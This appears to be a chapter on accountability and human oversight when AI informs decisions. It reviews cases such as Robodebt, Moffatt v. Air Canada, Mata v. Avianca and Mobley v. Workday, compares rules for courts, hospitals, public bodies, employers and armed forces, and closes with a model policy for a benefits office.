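The appeals officer pays the plumber and then asks how many other people had savings counted as earnings. Suppose the fault came with the update that led the office to wrongly refuse 60 self-employed applicants in a month. If one in ten challenged the decision, she would hear from six. The other 54 would get their money only if the office looked for them.

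The team leader should first switch off recommendations for self-employed applicants, even before anyone knows the cause. The systems manager keeps a copy of the faulty version, since replacing it could destroy evidence. Then the office reopens every decision made with that version, including those nobody challenged, and pays what it owes. It shouldn't wait for the inquiry, because the office and the developer may argue about the cause for months, and the applicants are entitled to the money whatever the outcome.

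Back payments may not be enough. If the plumber sold his van to pay the rent, he has lost customers as well. Under Ji's proposal of "counterfactual reparation", an institution should acknowledge the possibilities its mistake closed off and try to repair the loss. For the plumber, that might mean compensation for lost work, but the office can seldom know exactly what would have happened without the mistake.

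Only then should someone establish what happened and who was at fault. They should be independent of everyone on the responsibility chart, including the office head who chose the AI. The inquiry should also compare what each person knew with what they had the power to do. A caseworker with 3.6 minutes per file may have signed ten wrong refusals, but the operations manager who set her caseload may be more to blame.

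### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated rule rather than AI, went wrong at almost every one of these steps. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

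Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She reported everything correctly. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 would give her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system could then treat her benefits as an overpayment, and people in her position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

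Some people appealed, and from 2017 members of an independent tribunal set aside their debts because averaging income couldn't prove that anyone owed money. Officials accepted the individual rulings but kept averaging other people's income, so the appeals helped the people who brought them and hardly anyone else. The government stopped only in late 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to refund about A$720 million.

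The system did what its designers intended, so nobody could blame a malfunction. A royal commission that reported in 2023 examined the conduct of the people involved. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, and it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

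The inquiry also affected compensation. An earlier settlement had included A$112 million on top of refunds, when the judge saw no proof that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. After the commission published its evidence, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. An early settlement can pay people quickly, but it may undervalue what they suffered if it comes before the documents are public.

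### Blaming the system

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's reasoning is hard to fault, although a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts.

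Blaming the software has also done little to help lawyers who file invented court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponents couldn't find the cases, the lawyers filed supposed extracts, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool for help, but fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

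In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his own client, who had used AI tools. The court referred him to his regulator and warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings or, for the most serious misconduct, a criminal investigation.

Courts can reasonably be this strict with lawyers, because a lawyer who doesn't know that a case is fake can find out in a few minutes by looking it up. But a caseworker may have no practical way to discover that an update has changed how an AI reads irregular income. Blaming her just as readily would make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over.

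Some American states have excluded the defence by law. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In Connecticut, employers accused of discrimination have been unable to cite their use of an automated tool as a defence since 1 October 2026, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. Courts there may still consider how well an employer tested the tool for bias and how it responded to the results, according to CBIA's *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*.

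Under the California rule, the person harmed still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The second argument raises a problem similar to the responsibility gap that Matthias described, and it is most likely to succeed when careful testing wouldn't have revealed the failure.

### Mobley v. Workday

A software company can also defend itself by saying that people made the decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after employers using its recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools "don't make hiring decisions", according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.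 It says its customers keep full control.

The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she let the applicants argue that the software had a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantaged some groups whether or not anyone intended it to. She also accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers. One reason was to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). If Workday couldn't be liable as an agent, applicants might have to sue hundreds of employers separately, and each could say that it had trusted the software.

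In June 2026 Lin also let most of the latest claims proceed. Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable under California law if the employer wasn't. Lin disagreed because an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, as lawyers who defend employers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

The main dispute now is whether the applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people with age claims join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to approve a class action over race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions of people. Hoff (2026) reported in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* that on 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group too, arguing that the applicants can't show that its tools affected them all in the same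 way. Lin is due to hear arguments in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*, a translated Reuters report. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Some of the applicants' evidence sounds stronger than it is. A later episode of *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports their claim that rejection rates for Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce. That would rule out chance, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. If employers rejected 70% of one group of a million people and 71% of another group the same size, the difference would be about 15 standard deviations. The applicants also point to rejections sent quickly, at night or at weekends. These suggest that no person read the application, but a simple rule set by an employer,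 such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, would produce the same pattern.

Still, this is the right kind of evidence to look for. Workday claims that its customers make the decisions. If an employer rejected someone at two in the morning, minutes after she applied, Workday would need to explain when anyone at that employer had decided about her.

### The new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them.

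If the hospital whose program confused pounds with kilograms were in the EU and had bought the program after that date, the patient who bled could sue the developer. She would probably struggle to prove how the software had failed, so the directive gives her some help. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction, as this one arguably did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or its link to the harm is likely.

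The developer couldn't reduce what it owes her by arguing that the doctor and the pharmacist should have caught the dose. Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the injured person, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from the hospital. This rule weakens one incentive to involve a person merely to take the blame. The developer is also responsible for updates under its control, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that the program worked properly when the hospital bought it.

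The plumber would get no compensation under these rules, even in Lyon, because they don't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Someone wrongly refused a benefit, a loan or a job would have to use other laws, and the European Commission has withdrawn the draft AI liability law that might have made such claims easier.

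### Liable for following, liable for ignoring

A patient can also sue the hospital or, in some countries, the doctor. A negligence case usually depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have. She may be liable if she follows bad advice from an AI that a competent colleague would have questioned, or ignores good advice that the colleague would have taken. Price, Gerke and Cohen, in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argued that this encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Doctors who do so lose much of the benefit of an AI that is better than they are.

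People who miss something that an AI flagged may be blamed more than if they had no AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When there was no AI, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did, and when the AI had also missed it, 50% did. These were online participants who read a short description, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the case. But a radiologist who knew of these results might report every shadow that the AI flags, and patients would then have needless scans.

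Fewer participants sided with the patient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. A hospital can therefore protect its doctors by recording the AI's error rate at the time, along with each doctor's reason for disagreeing. Another radiologist can assess a reason such as "AI flagged a bleed; I think it is an artefact from the patient moving, because the same line continues outside the skull." The same note could help the patient's case if the reason was bad, so some doctors will be tempted to write less.

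The hospital could reduce that temptation by promising to cover claims against any doctor who recorded an honest reason for her decision, whether or not she agreed with the AI. If it covered only those who agreed, doctors would soon start agreeing with the AI to protect themselves. The hospital would still have to discipline doctors for carelessness, and some would write detailed notes to justify careless decisions.

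## Writing the rule for courts, hospitals, public bodies, employers and armed forces

An institution that wants people rather than AI to decide has to put that in writing, just as a hospital that promises to cover its doctors has to write down its promise. A judge who reads "The judge remains responsible" learns whom people will blame, but not what she has to do before she signs. A useful rule specifies what she has to do, what AI may not do, what the people affected will learn about it, who checks that staff comply, and what happens if they don't. Most institutions that have written such rules answered some of these questions well and left others open.

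### Courts

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched guidelines on using AI in courts in December 2025. They contain 15 principles, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference point for countries that write their own rules, so they are only advisory.

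In a UNESCO survey reported by UNDP, the UN's development agency, 73% of judicial staff asked for mandatory regulation. Although 44% already used AI tools at work, only 9% had received any training or guidance from their institution. The share who had received training could be even lower, because some of that 9% may have received only a written guide.

These figures are old and rest on few answers. DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) dates the survey to late 2023 and describes the 44% as people who used ChatGPT. According to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, just over 500 people in 96 countries responded, an average of about five per country, which is too few to show how common AI is in any one country's courts.

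Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, set binding rules for any court that builds or uses AI in its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria issued much shorter guidelines for its own judges on 14 May 2026. These sound stricter, because judges "must not use GenAI for judicial decision-making" (GenAI is generative AI, which produces text, images or other content). The table compares both with a May 2025 draft of UNESCO's guidelines, as summarised in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*.

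| | UNESCO draft | Brazil | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The judge, who answers for any AI output she uses | The judge, who stays fully responsible | The judge |
| What AI may not do | Take in confidential data, if it is an outside tool | Predict reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour, rank people's credibility, read emotions | Make judicial decisions, if it is generative |
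| What the parties learn | Which passages AI wrote | That the court uses AI, but a ruling need not mention it | Nothing required |
| Who checks | The courts | A national committee | The court, which approves the tools |
| After a breach | Nothing | A deadline to correct it, and possibly referral to another body | Nothing stated |

Brazil's list of banned uses is more precise than Victoria's ban. A Brazilian judge probably couldn't cite a COMPAS score at sentencing, as Eric Loomis's judge did, because the CNJ bans judges from basing a ruling even partly on software that assesses people's traits or behaviour to predict crime. Victoria's ban wouldn't cover COMPAS, which isn't generative. Other clauses might keep such a score out, since Victorian judges must exercise their own judgement and may use only approved tools in their cases. But a judge who read only the ban could think that risk scores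 were allowed.

Neither text draws a clear line between helping and deciding. In Brazil, software that concludes how the law applies to a set of facts is high-risk, so it needs audits and a published impact assessment. Software that drafts text for a ruling is low-risk, provided the judge supervises it, writes the final version and gives it instructions, especially on the merits. A draft ruling nearly always contains a conclusion, so whether the software is helping or deciding depends on whether the judge reached her own conclusion first. The court's system must automatically log that she used AI, but the log doesn't show whether she had already made up her mind.

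Under Victoria's guidelines, judges may use AI to find documents, produce summaries and chronologies, help with legal research and proofread, but none of this replaces reading or listening to the evidence. That condition is sensible because a judge who reads the file can notice what the summary left out. New South Wales is stricter. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that judges there may not use generative AI to analyse evidence or even to proofread a judgment. It also found that England's guidance advises judges against using AI for legal research, while Utah's permits it. The commission recommended against listing permitted uses because any list would soon be out of date.

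Courts disagree most about disclosure. Colombia requires judges to state whether, how and with which tools they used AI in a decision, while New Zealand tells its judges they needn't disclose that they used a chatbot. Victoria's Supreme Court told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that it opposed disclosure where AI only supports a decision, because the court's reasons "stand on their own" and a higher court can correct them.

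This is convincing for mistakes that a reader can find in the reasons, such as a misread statute. But suppose an AI chronology leaves out a text message, the judge doesn't notice, and her reasons never mention it. The losing side can see that she overlooked the message, but has no cause to suspect that the software dropped other evidence too. A working group of the New York City Bar Association argued that disclosure would help parties raise concerns and help higher courts review decisions. The commission preferred a public list of the tools courts offer their judges. A list is enough for a spellchecker, but parties should know if AI summarised the evidence in their case.

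Enforcement is weak in both places. Brazil's committee can order audits and set deadlines for corrections, and courts must report incidents to it within 72 hours of identifying them. But its monitoring is explicitly non-disciplinary, so it can only refer a breach to a body with the power to act. The courts' own institutions hold all the votes on the committee, while representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and the public may only speak.

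The Supreme Court of Victoria warns that people who file inaccurate documents may have to pay costs, whether or not they used AI. Its guidelines for judges don't mention any penalty. It makes sense to treat judges differently, because a judge who feared punishment from colleagues would be less independent, and parties can still appeal. But an appeal is a poor remedy for a breach that the parties cannot discover.

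### Hospitals

In most rules of this kind, a person reviews AI's advice to protect whoever the decision affects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats the doctor's review as a reason not to regulate the software.

In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. An AI that looks for torn ligaments in knee scans is therefore a device, even if it gives clear reasons for its findings. Another condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software is meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations,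 so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

This condition concerns the software's purpose, so a company can meet it even if doctors accept every recommendation without looking at its basis. Doctors who do look can still be misled, as some were in Chanda and colleagues' trial. The exemption therefore relies on doctors' review as a safeguard without requiring anyone to test whether it works.

The dosing program that confused pounds with kilograms shows what the condition can achieve. A doctor looking at a slim man can see what went wrong if the screen displays his weight as 180 kg next to the formula and the dose, but not if it displays only the dose. The condition gives companies a strong reason to display all three, though a hurried doctor may still not look at the weight.

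The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that replaced a 2022 version in January, relaxed the agency's position on software that offers a single recommendation. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* explains that the agency will now use "enforcement discretion" if the recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA doesn't intend to apply its device rules to such software, though it could reverse this policy without Congress's approval.

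Critics of the 2022 guidance, including a senior senator, had complained that it added conditions with little basis in the law and held back useful software. They have a point about single recommendations, because if only one treatment makes sense, a list padded with worse ones wastes the doctor's time. But a single recommendation also gives her nothing to compare it with, and the software's developer decides that only one treatment makes sense.

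The law binds companies. The FDA's guidance only explains how the agency reads that law, and Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* calls the guidance non-binding. According to Katten, software probably won't be regulated as a device if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear. It probably will be if it interprets images, gives urgent instructions or hides its logic.

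General-purpose chatbots fit badly into this scheme. In 2025 Gary Weissman and colleagues tested whether two popular language models would give the kind of advice that the FDA regulates as a medical device, and both readily did. The test didn't examine how hospitals use the models, but it suggests that a product's stated purpose is a poor guide to what doctors will get from it.

In Ireland, the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which promotes safety and quality in health and social care, published an evidence review and draft national guidance on AI in January 2026. O'Shea (2026) reports in *HIQA publishes first national guidance on AI in healthcare* that the final version followed in July and is intended for all health and social care services. It aims to raise awareness and build good practice. HIQA describes its national guidance as helping staff put its national standards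 into practice, so this document is also advisory.

The two approaches complement each other. The FDA can require a company to change its product but doesn't give doctors more time to review a recommendation. A hospital can give them that time, but it can't easily make a company reveal how its software works. The Irish guidance is too recent for anyone to have studied whether hospitals follow it.

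### Public bodies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019, last revised in 2025) comes closest to setting AI's role decision by decision. It binds most federal departments and covers software that helps an official decide as well as software that replaces the official. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that places it on one of four levels, depending largely on how serious the effects are and whether they can be reversed. The system may decide by itself at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

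Someone wrongly refused a benefit can lose her home, so a system like the benefits office's would probably be on one of the higher levels. The directive would also require the office to publish its assessment, explain refusals and tell applicants how to challenge them. But a caseworker who confirms a recommendation within a minute has arguably made the "final decision", so the office would still need to define what she must do before confirming it.

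The department also does its own scoring, so it has a reason to choose mild answers. Peer reviewers check the higher-level systems, but only if the department accepts that the directive applies. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools that the Canadian government had used or tested, and only 18 of them appeared in its public register of assessments. Many of the others were probably exempt because they were experiments, predated the directive or didn't affect decisions about anyone. Outsiders can't tell how many, because a department that decides it is exempt publishes nothing.

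In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) sets the rules for civilian agencies in its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The memorandum focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements.

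The memorandum is stronger than most such texts because it specifies what happens after a breach, but it has two weaknesses. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system, though the officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB. The agency must also judge whether AI is "a principal basis" for its decisions, and it could get this wrong in good faith, as many employers in the ICO's recruitment study did.

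### Employers

In September 2026 California adopted a law against letting AI alone decide whom to fire. Such a law protects workers only if it is clear what a person has to add to the decision. If a warehouse's software lists the 20 slowest workers for dismissal and a manager clicks "approve all", a court could find either that a person took part in the decision or that the software made it alone.

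Two other Californian texts show how lawmakers can deal with this. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have banned employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If they relied on it primarily, a person would have had to review the case and gather other information, such as personnel files or the views of colleagues. The manager in the warehouse would then have had to find out whether one of the slow workers had been training a new colleague all month.

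The other text is a set of rules from California's privacy agency, which employers have to follow from January 2027 when they use AI for significant decisions about staff. Under these rules, human involvement counts only if the person:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to decide
- reviews the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision

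A manager who approved the whole list without reading it would fail the second condition. But the rules set no minimum review time, and a company could probably produce a training certificate and a job description for almost any manager.

Researchers have studied compliance more closely in New York City. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of software they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgement. The city then defined this narrowly, so a score counts only if it is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a person's conclusion.

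Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers about six months later and found published audits from 18 of them. They called the result "null compliance" because nobody could tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law. An employer that believed its recruiters gave the score little weight could lawfully publish nothing. State auditors reported in 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. An employer can avoid an audit of its AI by claiming that people make the decisions, and nobody routinely checks that claim.

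### Armed forces

US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so a person doesn't have to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before the armed forces use them.

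In a 2018 paper the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term. A ship's defence against a salvo of missiles may have to fire faster than a sailor can approve each shot, so the human judgement lies in deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. Baum and colleagues propose similar oversight for AI agents, with a person setting limits beforehand. This is reasonable on the open sea, where little else flies that fast, but in a city a commander can't foresee who will walk into the area an hour later.

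The directive binds the armed forces, but the word "appropriate" sets no standard that an outsider could measure. The officials who review a weapon work for the department that wants it, the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the results aren't public. As a result, nobody outside the government can study compliance.

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell out over who should set such limits. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for every lawful purpose.

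Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. It didn't oppose autonomous weapons in principle and said they might one day prove essential to national defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, that the law already limited what it could do, and that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

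Neither gave way, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, blocked both measures while the lawsuit continued. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered that case.

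Both sides had a good argument. The Pentagon's assurance was weaker than a rule, because its own directive permits autonomous weapons and it can rewrite that directive at any time. But nobody elected Anthropic, and a limit in one company's terms no longer applies once the customer switches to a supplier without it. A law passed by Congress would avoid both problems, because neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could change it alone.

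### A policy for the benefits office

The benefits office can borrow from all of these texts. Its one-page policy is below in italics. Each clause is followed by the weakness in an existing text that the clause is meant to avoid.

1. *This policy covers any software that scores, ranks, summarises, recommends or drafts anything about an applicant.* Victoria's ban covers only generative AI, so its wording misses risk scores.

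2. *AI may send letters about missing payslips and recommend decisions on ordinary applications. In cases of suspected fraud and requests to waive a debt, it may only find facts. It has no part in emergency payments. Any other use needs written approval from the head of the office, who publishes her reasons.* Victoria's guidelines don't define "judicial decision-making", so each judge has to work out where support ends.

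3. *The caseworker named in the letter makes the decision. She may depart from a recommendation without anyone's permission, and disagreeing takes no more steps than agreeing.* The White House memorandum requires suitable oversight, but doesn't stop an agency from making every override a chore.

4. *Before she signs, she opens the documents behind the figures that decide the case. If the applicant is self-employed, she records her own decision before she sees the recommendation, and the software logs the time of each step.* A Brazilian court's log has to show that a judge used AI, but not whether she had already reached a view.

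5. *Nobody gets more files than she can review at an average of 12 minutes each. If the office can't keep to this, it treats its decisions as automated and gives applicants the safeguards that the law requires.* California's privacy rules require a person to review the relevant information, but not that her employer give her time to do it.

6. *Nobody has a target for agreeing with the AI, for overriding it or for the number of refusals.* Brazil guarantees judges final authority over AI, but people seldom use an authority that counts against them in an appraisal.

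7. *Every refusal letter states what the AI recommended, which facts it used and which of them the caseworker checked.* Brazilian judges may leave AI out of their rulings, and Victoria's guidelines don't require judges to tell the parties anything.

8. *Anyone who is refused can have the appeals officer decide the case again. She takes no part in first decisions, and she reaches her own view before she reads the old one.* The White House memorandum promises human review only where appropriate, and the agency decides when that is.

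9. *Each month an auditor who doesn't report to the head of the office draws 180 files for a blind second decision and adds 60 seeded errors to the queue. The auditor publishes the results.* Canadian departments score their own systems, and New York employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

10. *If a result crosses a limit set in advance, the team leader takes the agreed step the same day. Nobody can waive this.* An American agency's chief AI officer can waive the minimum requirements, and the deputy defence secretary can waive a weapons review.

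11. *If a caseworker signs without opening the documents, the office decides the case again and keeps paying anyone it was already paying. If she signed because she had too many files, the operations manager answers for it.* Victoria's guidelines set no consequence for a breach, and Brazil's committee can't discipline anyone.

12. *These limits apply whatever the developer's contract allows. The office announces any change to them three months ahead and invites objections.* Anthropic's limits lasted only as long as its customer accepted them, and the Pentagon can change its own directive without asking anyone outside the government.
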